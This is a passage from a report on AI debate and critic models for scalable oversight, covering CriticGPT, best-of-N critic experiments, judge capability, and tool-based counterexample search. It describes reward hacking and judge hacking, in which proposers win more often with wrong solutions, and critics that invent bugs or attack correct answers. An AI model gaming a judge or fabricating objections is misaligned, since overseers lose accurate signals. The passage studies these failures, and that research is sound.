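A critic may also recognise a wrong answer without being able to convince the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a critic trained with the true labels learned to classify answers reasonably well, but a critic rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict improved only slowly. The researchers suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge changed its first assessment too rarely.

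### Real and invented bugs in CriticGPT

OpenAI faced the selection problem when it trained models to help people review code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that wrote comments on short pieces of code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code, recorded them, and ranked several critiques of the altered code. The team trained a reward model to predict these rankings, and trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

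Critiques that listed more problems were more likely to include the inserted bug, but also more likely to include trivial complaints and bugs that did not exist. Models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones.

To control this trade-off, the team added a search at inference time. The search forced the model to start a comment by quoting a passage of the code, and drew four continuations. It kept the two that the reward model scored highest, forced another comment onto each, and again drew four continuations of each. After four rounds it had 28 critiques, and it chose the one with the highest value of

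reward score + length bonus × number of quoted passages.

A larger bonus favours longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also contain more invented ones. McAleese and colleagues could therefore adjust this balance by changing the bonus, without retraining the critic. The standard setting produced about four comments per critique. They did not know which balance would be best for critiques used to train other models, because testing each setting would have required a separate round of data collection and training.

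This rule comes close to selecting by effect on the judge, since the reward model imitates human evaluators. However, those evaluators had inserted the bugs themselves, so unlike a debate judge, they knew which critiques identified them. This knowledge seems to have mattered, because contractors agreed with each other less when they compared critiques of unaltered code, and critics trained only on those comparisons did much worse.

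People also improved the selection by hand. Some contractors edited critiques by CriticGPT, often deleting comments and seldom adding any. The edited critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented bugs.

OpenAI later built the automated reviewer that Trębacz and colleagues describe, having found CriticGPT's design unsuitable for everyday use. The new reviewer can look through the whole codebase and run code. In tests with GPT-5, these abilities led to more critical bugs caught and fewer false alarms, so better information improved both sides of the trade-off at once. The team also wrote down what makes a finding worth showing. If P is the probability that the finding is correct, S is what a correct finding saves, V is the cost of checking it and F is the damage from a false alarm, the expected value of showing it is

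P × S − V − (1 − P) × F.

This is positive when P is greater than (V + F)/(S + F). For example, suppose missing a bug would waste an hour of a programmer's time, checking a comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes ten minutes more. The reviewer should then show any finding that is more than 21% likely to be correct. If missing the bug would waste only 15 minutes, the threshold is 60%. The rule depends on the reviewer's confidence being accurate, and a critic that repeats a mistaken trace with full confidence would pass either threshold.

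The right threshold also depends on the purpose. OpenAI accepts more false alarms when training models to write code than in the reviewer that programmers see, because in training it wants to catch as many mistakes as possible. Elasky and colleagues similarly argue that in debate, rewarding a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward.

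### An experiment with 50 critiques of every solution

In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment measured what a critic gains by choosing objections for their effect on the judge. For each question, a model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. This took about 52,500 model calls and cost roughly $500 per question. A weaker model then read each line of debate and answered "yes" or "no" to whether the solution was correct. The proposer's score was the probability the judge gave to "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

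The resulting game tree let the researchers vary how selective each side was without generating any new text. A best-of-10 critic draws ten of the 50 critiques at random, possibly drawing the same one twice, and uses the one that gives the proposer the lowest score. If r is a critique's rank, counting up from the least damaging, the chance that the critic uses it is

(r/50)^10 − ((r − 1)/50)^10.

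The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above r, and the second is the chance that every draw ranks below it. The critique used has an 18% chance of being the most damaging one and a 65% chance of being among the five most damaging.

The researchers calculated each solution's expected score against such a critic and selected among the solutions in the same way, favouring those with high scores. They focused on proposer accuracy, the probability that the selected solution is correct, because training would push the proposer towards whatever solutions win. A judge that is often wrong can still improve the proposer, provided its errors do not systematically favour wrong solutions.

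The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both debaters and Qwen3.6-35B as the judge. Other experiments used GPT-5.4-mini or GLM-5.2 as debaters, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash or Gemma 4 12B as judges. The 28 questions were programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench, theorems to prove in the formal language Lean from miniF2F, and grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1. The researchers chose questions that Sonnet 4.6 solved in more than 5% and at most 60% of attempts, so that selection could help.

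Without a critic, selecting solutions by the judge's score worked on the grid puzzles, where going from one solution to the best of 20 raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. On the LiveCodeBench problems, it led to judge hacking, in which the proposer won more often but its solutions were correct less often. Adding a critic reduced judge hacking on both the programming problems and the Lean theorems, so the proposer won less often and accuracy rose.

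Making the critic more selective barely changed proposer accuracy. In all three domains, the difference between an unselective critic and a best-of-10 critic was within the margin of error. The same was true for 30 questions drawn at random from those that Sonnet 4.6 got right only some of the time. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy on the programming problems and grid puzzles but lowered it on the Lean theorems. Selecting the best rebuttals also made little difference.

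Arcadia also gave the proposer a thinking budget equal to the length of the longest debate, to see whether debate helped only by adding text. Debate still did better than the extra thinking on programming problems and grid puzzles, but worse on the Lean theorems. Proofs seem to depend more on a long chain of reasoning by the proposer than on criticism.

### The right input with the wrong arithmetic

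The effect varied widely between questions, which the average does not show. On five of the ten LiveCodeBench problems, the best-of-10 critic improved accuracy. In these cases a numerical counterexample was just within the critic's ability, so only some critiques included one, and selection favoured those.

One of these problems involves a random walk on a tree with N arms, each M steps long, joined at a central point. A walker starts at the centre and moves to a random neighbouring point at each step. The task is to calculate the expected number of steps the walker takes to visit every point. The proposer guessed the formula NM(NM + N − 1), which gives the correct answer of 20 for the sample case N = 2, M = 2.

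The correct formula follows from symmetry. The walker takes M² steps on average to get from the centre to the end of an arm, and another M² to get back. Each trip is equally likely to reach any of the N ends, so the walker needs N(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N) trips out on average to reach them all, and it need not return from the last. With two arms, that averages three trips out and two back, or 5M² steps. The proposer's formula gives 4M² + 2M, which equals 5M² only when M = 2, the sample case.

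The smallest counterexample is N = 2, M = 1, a line of three points with the walker in the middle. The first step always reaches one end. Reaching the opposite end then takes 2² = 4 more steps on average, for a total of 5, but the proposer's formula gives 6.

The experiment's weak critique tested this input but miscalculated the answer as 6, and concluded that the formula "accidentally" matched again. Its other completed checks all used a single arm, where the proposer's formula is always right. It then correctly said that the formula's value of 48 for N = 3, M = 2 was almost certainly wrong, but didn't give the right value, which is 40, or any other value of its own. The judge still put the proposer's chance of being right at 0.59.

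The strong critique also used N = 2, M = 1. It calculated the answer as 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 and concluded that the formula was broken because it gives 6. The judge lowered the proposer's score to 0.0. The input does break the program, so rejecting the solution was correct, but both critiques' answers were off by one. The winning critique's error happened to produce an answer that disagreed with the formula.

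A selection rule based on the judge's response cannot distinguish this critique from a false one. If the proposer had submitted a correct program that printed 5, a critic could have claimed just as precisely that the answer was 4, and a judge that did not redo the calculation would have had the same reason to believe it. Confidence would not have helped to choose between the two critiques, since both called the formula "almost certainly wrong". Checking whether the program's output differs from the true value on that input would have helped. Also requiring the critic's own figure to be correct would have rejected a useful refutation.

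### When the critic cannot reach a counterexample

On another LiveCodeBench problem, the best-of-10 critic made accuracy worse. The task is to buy machines of two types to reach a required capacity at the lowest cost. The proposer's program searched for the cheapest mix by repeatedly narrowing the range of possible numbers of the second type. This works only if the cost falls to a single lowest point and then rises, but because one can't buy part of a machine, the cost can fall, rise and fall again.

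Even the strongest critique did not find an input on which the program fails. It correctly identified the weakness in the search, but it gave only two examples, and by its own account the program handles both. It also had a wrong cost in the first example, where the required capacity is 6, the first type of machine provides 2 units for a price of 3, and the second provides 3 units for 4. The critique gave the costs with zero, one and two machines of the second type as 9, 7 and 8. The correct costs are 9, 10 and 8, which show the rise and fall the critique described.

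The program fails if the required capacity is 9 instead of 6. The costs with zero, one, two and three machines of the second type are then 15, 13, 14 and 12. The program compares the middle two and, because 13 is less than 14, discards the option of three machines, so it reports a cost of 13 when the right answer is 12. Arcadia describes a counterexample as out of the critic's reach on this problem, but that limit applied to critics working without tools or reasoning. A script that tried small numbers would find this one quickly.

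When no critique contains a working counterexample, selecting the most damaging one can only favour critiques that sound convincing. The critic was also instructed never to concede, so it attacked correct solutions as well as wrong ones. The strongest attacks on correct solutions may therefore do at least as much damage as those on wrong solutions.

### Averaging over critiques

The unselective critic in Arcadia Alignment's experiment also benefited from extra samples, because its score for each solution was an average over all 50 critiques. The experiment therefore compared averaging over many critiques with picking the most damaging one. A follow-up analysis in the discussion under Arcadia's post separated the two effects. Averaging the judge's scores over more critiques had a large effect, while picking the most damaging critique added very little, except on programming problems with both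 a critic and a rebuttal.

Averaging over many critiques distinguishes wrong solutions from right ones if critiques of the wrong ones are, on average, even slightly more damaging. The single most damaging critique may not distinguish them, because almost every solution may have some critique that fools the judge.

But averaging gives little weight to rare discoveries. Suppose 49 critiques leave the proposer's score at 0.6 and one contains a decisive counterexample that takes it to 0. The average is 0.588, almost the same as without the counterexample. A best-of-10 critic uses the counterexample 18% of the time, for an expected score of 0.49, and a critic that could recognise it would use it every time. Averaging is therefore a poor substitute for a reliable check when few attempts find the flaw, and finding such flaws is the main reason to make more attempts.

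The experiment does not settle how much selection can help. Arcadia switched off the models' reasoning to save money, so critics started listing flaws before working out whether they were real. A critique could make several mistaken objections before a valid one, and by then the judge had good reason to doubt the critique. A critic that reasoned privately first could leave out the mistakes.

There were also few questions, and the estimates become noisier as selection gets stronger because they depend on fewer critiques. On programming problems with rebuttals, the more selective critic seemed to help slightly, but the researchers could not distinguish this from chance. Prompted critics may also have been good enough already for these questions, leaving little for selection to add. Letting the judge reason before answering changed little on the programming problems, except that it raised accuracy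 when there was no critic.

### What the judge has to be able to do

A well-chosen refutation does not help a judge that does not check it. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models, each with a stronger model as proposer and critic and a weaker one as judge. The critic read the proposer's answer and could either agree or disagree with it, so in effect it chose whether to object based on its own confidence. They compared this setup with consultancy, in which only the proposer argues, and scored the judge's verdicts by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on right and wrong answers.

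The table gives the shares of wrong and right answers that each critic rejected, calculated from the study's counts, and how much debate improved the judge's score.

| Debater and judge | Task | Wrong answers the critic rejected | Right answers the critic rejected | Gain over consultancy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Grid puzzles | 78% | 1% | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Grid puzzles | 49% | 3% | 15.7 |
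| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73% | 5% | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 47% | 4% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 63% | 16% | −0.2 |

The gains in the last two rows are too small to distinguish from zero. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt, because that prompt improved the judge's verdicts under consultancy.

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge tested the critic's claims. Claude Opus's reviews of the transcripts, which people did not double-check, suggest that in the three pairs where debate helped, the judge did its own checking in at least 78% of the correct verdicts examined, whatever the format. With gpt-oss-20B as the judge, the figure was 67–82% without a critic but only 16–31% with one. When there was a critic, gpt-oss-20B tended to summarise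 the critic's claims instead of testing them.

Two debates about code show the difference. In the first, the task was to build a tree whose subtree sizes add up to a given number. A judge without a critic retraced the sample cases and approved a faulty program. In the debate, the critic argued that the program accepted sums that no tree can have. The judge then traced a three-node example that neither debater had worked through. The program accepted a sum of 3, but the smallest possible sum for three nodes is 5, so the judge rejected the program.

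In the second case, the critic correctly said that a program fails on input 0, where the correct answer is 1, but wrongly said that the program prints 0. It actually prints 4. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrongly claimed that the program had a special rule for 0 that made it print 1, and approved the program with a stated confidence of 0.99. Unlike this judge, the one in the random-walk case accepted a real failing input that came with wrong arithmetic, but neither verdict depended on a correct check.

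In a June 2026 update that added mathematics problems, Elasky and colleagues describe a capability threshold for judges. This threshold does not depend simply on how many problems the judge can solve. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of its grid puzzles alone and benefited from debate, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of its programming problems and did not. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but it fits the researchers' view that the judge's ability to check a claim in that domain is what matters. The original study had only five pairs, so they could not cleanly separate this ability from other differences between the models.

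The mathematics results also complicate the threshold. As a judge, gpt-oss-20B scored 0.750 when it saw only the proposer's answer, 0.746 under debate and 0.682 under consultancy. Debate beat consultancy only because consultancy made the judge's verdicts worse.

Even capable judges may rely heavily on the critic. In the pair with Qwen3.5-122B as debater, the judge's recall (the share of cases it labels correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Part of this gap arises because questions that are hard for the critic are also hard for the judge. The researchers still think that much of debate's benefit comes from judges adopting the verdict of a better-informed critic. If so, extra search that improves the critic's choice would directly improve the judge's verdicts, but the judge would also adopt the critic's remaining errors.

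Making the judge stronger can reduce the benefit of debate, because a judge that can spot the flaws unaided has less to learn from the critic. When the researchers replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the same 122B model that played the critic, the advantage of debate over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. The judge's score in debates barely changed, from 0.833 to 0.837, so the gap narrowed because its score under consultancy rose.

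One commenter objected that a critic free to agree with the proposer makes this "a scaffolded grader" and not an adversarial debate. The researchers accepted that their game was not adversarial. This limits what we can conclude from the study about training, where a critic rewarded for winning may attack answers it believes are right. The commenter also worried that macro-F1 could favour debate just because judges say yes less often in debates. The researchers recalculated the results with a measure that gives random guessing no credit, and the gains remained.

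The study also suggests that the critic's first choice of objection matters most. In the three pairs where debate helped, judges reached the same verdict 94–99% of the time with or without the later rebuttals. Arcadia did find gains from rebuttals on code and grid puzzles, but its critics had to attack every solution, which gave the proposer more false objections to answer. Elasky and colleagues recommend rewarding critics for objections that the judge can test, such as a small failing input or a specific cell that breaks a puzzle's rule. They also suggest measuring the critic's advantage over the judge on a small set of questions with known answers before using debate to assign rewards.

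## Running code and searching for counterexamples

A critic with tools can test its objections before it makes them. If it suspects that a program fails on some kind of input, it can run the program on thousands of such inputs instead of tracing a few by hand. Testing more inputs per attempt raises the hit rate, and the judge can run the same test. In the random-walk debate, both critiques miscalculated the answer for three points in a line. A few thousand simulated walks would have given an average close to 5 and shown that the program's answer of 6 was wrong.

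The judge must take more on trust for some kinds of failure than for others. Anyone who runs the program can see a crash, but recognizing a wrong answer requires knowing the right one, either from a reliable second program or from working through a small case. If a function breaks a rule, for example by returning a negative distance, both sides first have to agree that the rule applies. The judge should also run the proposer's program directly, because a script the critic wrote could print anything.

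Tools work best against claims about every case, such as "this program works on every valid input", because one counterexample refutes them. They are less useful against claims that something exists, such as "some key opens this lock", because failed attempts refute that claim only if they cover every key.

### What each tool finds, and what it means when it finds nothing

In Java, the claim that a function for absolute values never returns a negative number is false for exactly one of about 4.3 billion 32-bit integers. The smallest of these integers is −2,147,483,648 and the largest is 2,147,483,647, so the smallest has no positive counterpart and the function returns it unchanged.

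**Random testing** needs a program, a way to generate inputs and a way to tell good outputs from bad ones. It returns any input that fails. The formula for repeated attempts by a model also applies here, with the share of failing inputs as the hit rate, but a test may take a microsecond instead of a minute. After a million tests without a failure, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in a million inputs fail, as long as the tests sample the inputs that matter. This doesn't help with the absolute-value function, because a million random tests have a 0.02% chance of hitting the one bad input.

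If the range of inputs is small enough, the critic can test every one. At a million tests per second, testing all 4.3 billion values of a 32-bit integer takes about 72 minutes, and finding no failure would prove the claim. Testing a function of two such integers this way would take more than 500,000 years.

In **property-based testing**, the user states a general rule and describes the permitted inputs, and the tool generates random inputs to look for one that breaks the rule. A typical rule is that decoding an encoded message gives back the original. Many tools try zeros, empty lists and extreme values more often than purely random selection would, so they have a good chance of finding the absolute-value bug. If they find nothing, the program may still be wrong in ways the rule does not cover. For example, a function that always returns zero would pass a test that absolute values are never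 negative.

**Fuzzing** starts from a program and a few sample inputs. The fuzzer changes the samples at random, usually keeping the variants that reach new parts of the code, and reports any input that causes a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check written into the program). The absolute-value function doesn't crash, so a fuzzer would report nothing unless someone had added an assertion about the sign. A long run without a crash may only mean that the fuzzer's inputs never passed an early check on their format.

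**Constraint solvers** work on a formula instead of a running program. The critic, or a tool on its behalf, translates the program into equations and adds the condition that the claim is false. In this example, the conditions are that x is negative, y equals −x in 32-bit arithmetic, and y is also negative. The solver returns x = −2,147,483,648 almost at once. If a solver reports that no solution exists, that proves the claim, provided the translation is faithful. It can also stop without an answer, which leaves the claim unsettled. Programs with many branches are hard to translate in full, since forty independent yes-or-no branches already allow about a trillion paths.

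**Bounded model checking** applies the same idea to everything a program can do within a fixed number of steps. Suppose a program stores a counter in one byte, which wraps round from 255 to 0 on the 256th increment. A check of the first 100 increments misses this bug, but a check of the first 300 finds it. A check that finds nothing proves only that no bug occurs within the bound, unless the tool can also show that no run lasts longer.

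**Proof assistants**, such as Lean and Isabelle, take a formal statement and a complete proof of it, and check every step. If the proof passes, the statement follows from the axioms, but a statement nobody has proved may still be true. A critic can refute a claim about all x by using a proof assistant to check a proof that a particular x violates it.

Isabelle and Lean also come with tools that look for counterexamples, called Nitpick and Plausible. In *Learning to Disprove*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) say these tools cope poorly with the complexity of real mathematics, so the team trained a language model to propose counterexamples and prove them in Lean. They made training problems by taking true theorems and deleting a condition from each. For example, "every prime greater than 2 is odd" becomes false without "greater than 2", and the counterexample is 2. Any counterexample has to violate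 the deleted condition, so the model could earn partial reward for finding a number that violated it, even if it could not finish the proof. The method produced about 575,000 candidate problems, though not all of them have a counterexample, because some deleted conditions were unnecessary. The trained model's success rate on a single attempt was 47–74% higher, in relative terms, than that of the strongest model they compared it with.

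### Solving a problem and breaking a wrong solution

*Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model that can solve a problem also finds it easy to break someone else's wrong solution. Its benchmark, REFUTE, contains 324 wrong solutions to problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. The model sees the problem and the wrong solution and has to write a program that prints a valid input on which the solution fails. A script checks that the input is valid, then compares the wrong solution's output with that of a correct one.

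The team chose wrong solutions that were hard to break. They preferred ones that had passed all the organisers' tests before another contestant found a failing input. The median solution passed 17 tests before it failed. The team then had a model, which did not see the wrong solutions, write a random test generator for each problem. In one minute, these generators broke 58 of 403 solutions (14%), and the team removed those. They also removed 21 solutions with planted errors.

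The table shows the percentage of wrong solutions that four models found counterexamples to under different conditions. The first column shows how many of the problems the models could solve, as estimated from their contest ratings.

| Model | Problems solvable | Prompt only | Running code | Random search | Random search with the correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high) | 48.7 | 8.6 | 6.8 | 8.3 | not reported |
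| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.0 | 5.8 | 8.6 | 4.0 | 9.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.8 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 15.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | not reported | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 7.7 |

The best models could solve nearly half of the problems but found counterexamples to fewer than a tenth of the wrong solutions. Showing o3-mini the correct solution, without a search, raised its score only to 9.3%. The gap is partly due to selection. The benchmark excludes any wrong solution that blind random testing broke, so a critic should do better on ordinary mistakes.

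Only R1 improved much when models could run up to ten code experiments before answering, and o3-mini did slightly worse. Running code did stop the DeepSeek models from submitting invalid inputs, which R1 had done 45 times without it.

In the random-search condition, models had to write an input generator and a slow but simple reference program, then run both for up to two minutes until the reference disagreed with the wrong solution. On average, 35% of these searches ended with a false counterexample, and in 86% of those cases the reference program was wrong. For o3-mini, faulty reference programs produced false counterexamples on 32% of all samples, while its success rate was 8.3%, so at most about one in five of its claimed counterexamples was real. With the correct solution as the reference, DeepSeek-V3's success rate nearly quadrupled. A critic debating an open question has no known correct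 solution to use, and the judge may need to work through a small failing input independently.

Random search still found flaws that prompting and running code missed. For o3-mini, it found counterexamples to a further 6% of the solutions. Using several kinds of search therefore seems to help, as mixing models does when the models miss different flaws.

Later models do far better on a related task. In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) built an agent that analyses a wrong solution, runs it on small inputs, and then tries random stress tests and inputs designed for that solution. It has several turns to revise an input that does not work. Its targets were solutions that had passed a benchmark's tests but failed the contest's official ones. The agent broke 64.8% of them with DeepSeek V3.2, 51.4% with GPT-5-Mini and 35.7% with Gemini 3 Flash.

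These figures are not comparable with REFUTE's. Shi and colleagues kept solutions that random tests could break, and counted solutions that ran out of time or memory as well as those that gave wrong answers. The agent also learned after each try whether its input had worked, because the system compared the solution's output with the correct one. An honest critic could get this kind of feedback on crashes and slow programs, but not always on wrong answers.

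Extended reasoning mattered much more than any one tool. Without it, DeepSeek V3.2's success rate fell from 64.8% to 23.8%. Removing the stress tests from the GPT-5-Mini agent lowered its success rate by only 1.3 percentage points, and removing the chance to revise inputs lowered it by 4.8. A specialised search for inputs that break programs using hashing applied to only 0.4% of solutions, but it succeeded on all of them.

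*CodeHacker* also measures how often wrong programs pass a set of tests. The original tests in CodeContests, a widely used collection of programming problems, accepted 22–24% of wrong solutions. An improved version, CodeContests+, still accepted 14–16%. Adding the inputs that the paper's agent had found lowered the figure to about 4%. A proposer could therefore have cited a perfect score on the older tests for a program that a targeted search would show to be wrong.

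### What a real bug costs

In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 search 100 popular Python packages for bugs, without knowing in advance where they were. The agent read the documentation and code, inferred rules that the code was supposed to obey, tested them, and decided whether each failure was a real bug. One bug it found was in a NumPy function that draws random numbers from a distribution with no negative values. Rounding errors sometimes made the function return negative numbers, and the maintainers fixed the bug.

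The agent produced 984 reports on 933 modules for $5,474, or $5.56 per report. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of 50 and judged that 56% described valid bugs and that 32% were also worth reporting to the maintainers. That comes to $9.93 per valid bug, or about $17 per bug worth reporting. Because the sample was so small, the true cost per valid bug could be anywhere from $8 to $13. It may be higher still, because the sample left out the fifth of reports that the model had rated lowest.

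When a critic can show the judge only a few objections, ranking the reports well matters as much as the overall share that are valid. Of the 21 reports that the model gave the highest possible score in its final grading, 18 were valid. Having people check reports can easily cost more than running the model. If a programmer paid $100 an hour takes 15 minutes to check a report, each check costs $25, or about $45 per valid bug when 56% of reports are valid.

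Much larger searches followed in 2026. In April, Anthropic gave selected organisations its Claude Mythos Preview model to look for vulnerabilities (bugs an attacker could use) in their own software. Epoch AI (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, reviewed the public evidence and distinguished finding a vulnerability from exploiting it (turning it into a working attack). On a combined index of about fifteen benchmarks that mostly measure exploitation, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

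The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is less clear. Across 21 organisations, disclosures of serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in usage credits, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on a similar budget. In curl, a data-transfer program that people had already checked with several AI tools, Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that Mythos Preview found more than the earlier tools had.

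Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in this area is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better. A model that can build a working exploit can check whether a suspected flaw is real. Better tools help an honest critic in the same way. Even if it suspects the same flaws as before, it can discard the false ones and demonstrate the rest.

The number of important flaws found does not grow in proportion to the amount of search. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reports that AI accounts for most of the extra vulnerabilities disclosed in curl and OpenSSL in 2026. But disclosures of severe vulnerabilities have generally accelerated less than those of minor ones, and lists of vulnerabilities that attackers have used have grown much more slowly than lists of known vulnerabilities.

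### The Jacobian conjecture

The clearest recent case of a refutation that is hard to find but easy to check is the refutation of the Jacobian conjecture, a mathematical conjecture from 1939. It concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of n complex numbers into another. The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how the map stretches or shrinks space near each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map can be undone locally, because nearby points go to different places. The conjecture was that such a polynomial map can also be undone globally, so that no two points go to the same place.

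In July 2026, a counterexample in three dimensions emerged from work with Anthropic's model Claude Fable. Writing u for 1 + xy, the map sends (x, y, z) to the point with these coordinates:

- u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Checking the counterexample takes two steps. The first is to calculate the Jacobian determinant, which is −2 everywhere. The second is to find two points that the map sends to the same place. It sends (0, 0, −1/4) to (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), u is −1/2, and the output's first coordinate is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. Its second coordinate is −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and its third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Both points go to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the map has no inverse. A judge who had never heard of the conjecture could check this with a calculator.

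In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) explains why brute force was unlikely to find the map. The map has degree seven, so its determinant could have degree as high as 18, and every term except the constant has to cancel. That gives roughly 1,300 equations in only 360 coefficients, 120 for each of the map's three polynomials in three variables. Trying just −1, 0 and 1 for each coefficient would mean testing about 10^172 maps, and it would still miss this one because some of its coefficients are larger.

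The map's structure helps explain the cancellation. Tao describes it as multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them can serve as the linear polynomial, so three different pairs give the same product. With a suitable normalisation, a small change in the cubic still determines the change in each pair, so multiplication is reversible locally but not globally. Surprisingly, a three-dimensional slice of these pairs is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. A search among structured constructions could find this example, but a search through lists of coefficients almost certainly would not.

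Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the map in Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, and a separate check in Lean appeared on the day of the announcement. An honest critic with this map would have won a debate about the conjecture within minutes. A month earlier, the critic would probably have had no counterexample to present, and 87 years without one would have looked like good evidence for the proposer. The conjecture remains open in two dimensions, where failing to find a counterexample still doesn't prove it.

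The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* lists two more old conjectures that were announced to be false in July 2026, one of them 153 years old. But most of AI's results in mathematics are not counterexamples. In October 2026, OpenAI released full or partial solutions to 372 open problems, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted 78 counterexamples among them, or 21%. This matters for debate because an honest proposer defending a true claim about all cases needs a proof rather than an example.

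The cost per result depends on whether one counts failed attempts. Leech and colleagues put it very roughly at $100 to $1,000 for each of the 372 problems OpenAI's model solved, out of about 4,000 it tried. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each success cost about 11 times as much, or $1,100 to $11,000. For an earlier set of ten results, OpenAI put the total cost of the tokens needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that this excluded failed attempts and the cost of developing the model. A critic needs to budget for failures because it cannot know beforehand which claims it will be able to refute.

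### Where tools stop

Every tool described here needs a test that a computer can run, and many claims can't be tested that way. A critic may argue that a historian has misread a letter, or that a study's volunteers differ from the people its conclusions are about. The critic can look up the letter or rerun the study's statistics, but neither settles whether the interpretation is right. Simulations help only if the judge trusts their assumptions. In Barnes's puzzle about water squirting from two pipes, a simulation would need assumptions about friction and pressure, which is close to what the two sides were arguing about.

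Even for software, people can disagree about what a program is supposed to do. The agent that Maaz and colleagues tested reported that a Python library sometimes gave a date for Easter that was not a Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function was using a different calendar, though they agreed that it was confusing. In another case, the agent found that an object called LookupDict did not behave like a Python dictionary, but its maintainer had already said that it was not meant to. The two researchers who graded the agent's reports also agreed only modestly, with a kappa of 0.31 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). If the proposer can reply that the behaviour is correct, a failing input does not end the debate, but it does narrow it to a question about intentions, which the judge may find easier than the original one.

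Mathematics has the same difficulty in a milder form. Paul Erdős stated some of his problems ambiguously, and Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects them, had to work out the most sensible version of each (Quanta Magazine, 2026). A proof assistant verifies only the formal statement, so someone has to compare that statement with the original question. This comparison can be quick. According to Leech and colleagues, one of OpenAI's October results, which limits where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie, has a formal statement that is nine lines long and uses a standard library's definition of the function. The comparison is harder when a statement relies on many new definitions.

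In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue that specification is one of three basic flaws in automated proof. They also object that a proof becomes shared knowledge only after people have read, criticised and absorbed it. That is a serious concern for mathematics, but a debate judge needs to understand only the statement being proved, not the proof. If the wording of that statement decides who wins, the debaters have a strong incentive to argue over it.

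Forecasts are the hardest case because the judge has to give a verdict before the outcome is known. Suppose a proposer claims that a new bridge toll will cut traffic by 20% within five years. A critic can test the forecasting model on past tolls, and if it fails badly on those, the judge has a reason for doubt. If the model does well, the future may still differ from the past. Even waiting for the outcome may not settle the question. If a forecaster gave a 70% chance that traffic would fall and it rises instead, that doesn't prove the forecast wrong, because it left a 30% chance that traffic would not fall.

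A tool can refute a forecast that contradicts itself. If a proposer gives a 70% chance that traffic will fall by at least 10% and an 80% chance that it will fall by at least 20%, a short script can flag the error, because the second event cannot be more likely than the first. The script will not catch a bad forecast whose probabilities are consistent.

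## How much search a hard-to-check argument can demand

Many claims rest on human judgement at every step, so no program can test them. To refute such a claim, a critic has to find a false step in the argument, and a detailed argument can have billions of steps. Whether a fixed multiple of the usual compute is enough depends on how many layers the argument has and how few false steps can overturn the conclusion. A fixed number of attempts is enough if both stay constant as questions get harder, but if the number of layers grows, the number of attempts needed can grow exponentially with it.

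### Arguments as trees

Theorists of debate treat an argument as a tree, with the proposer's main claim at the top. The proposer supports it with q sub-claims, supports each of those with q more, and continues for d layers, until the claims are simple enough for a person to judge directly. The bottom layer has q^d claims, so checking the whole argument takes q^d human judgements. Before the debate, both sides agree on a rule for deciding whether a claim holds based on the answers to its sub-claims.

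In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that claims a modelling assumption in its social science paper is justified. Under the agreed rule, the assumption is justified if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it, so there is one sub-claim for each paper. If each claim split into 99 sub-claims over five layers, the argument would end in 99^5 claims, or about 9.5 billion. At a minute each, one person would need about 18,000 years to check them.

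### How well wrong answers can hide

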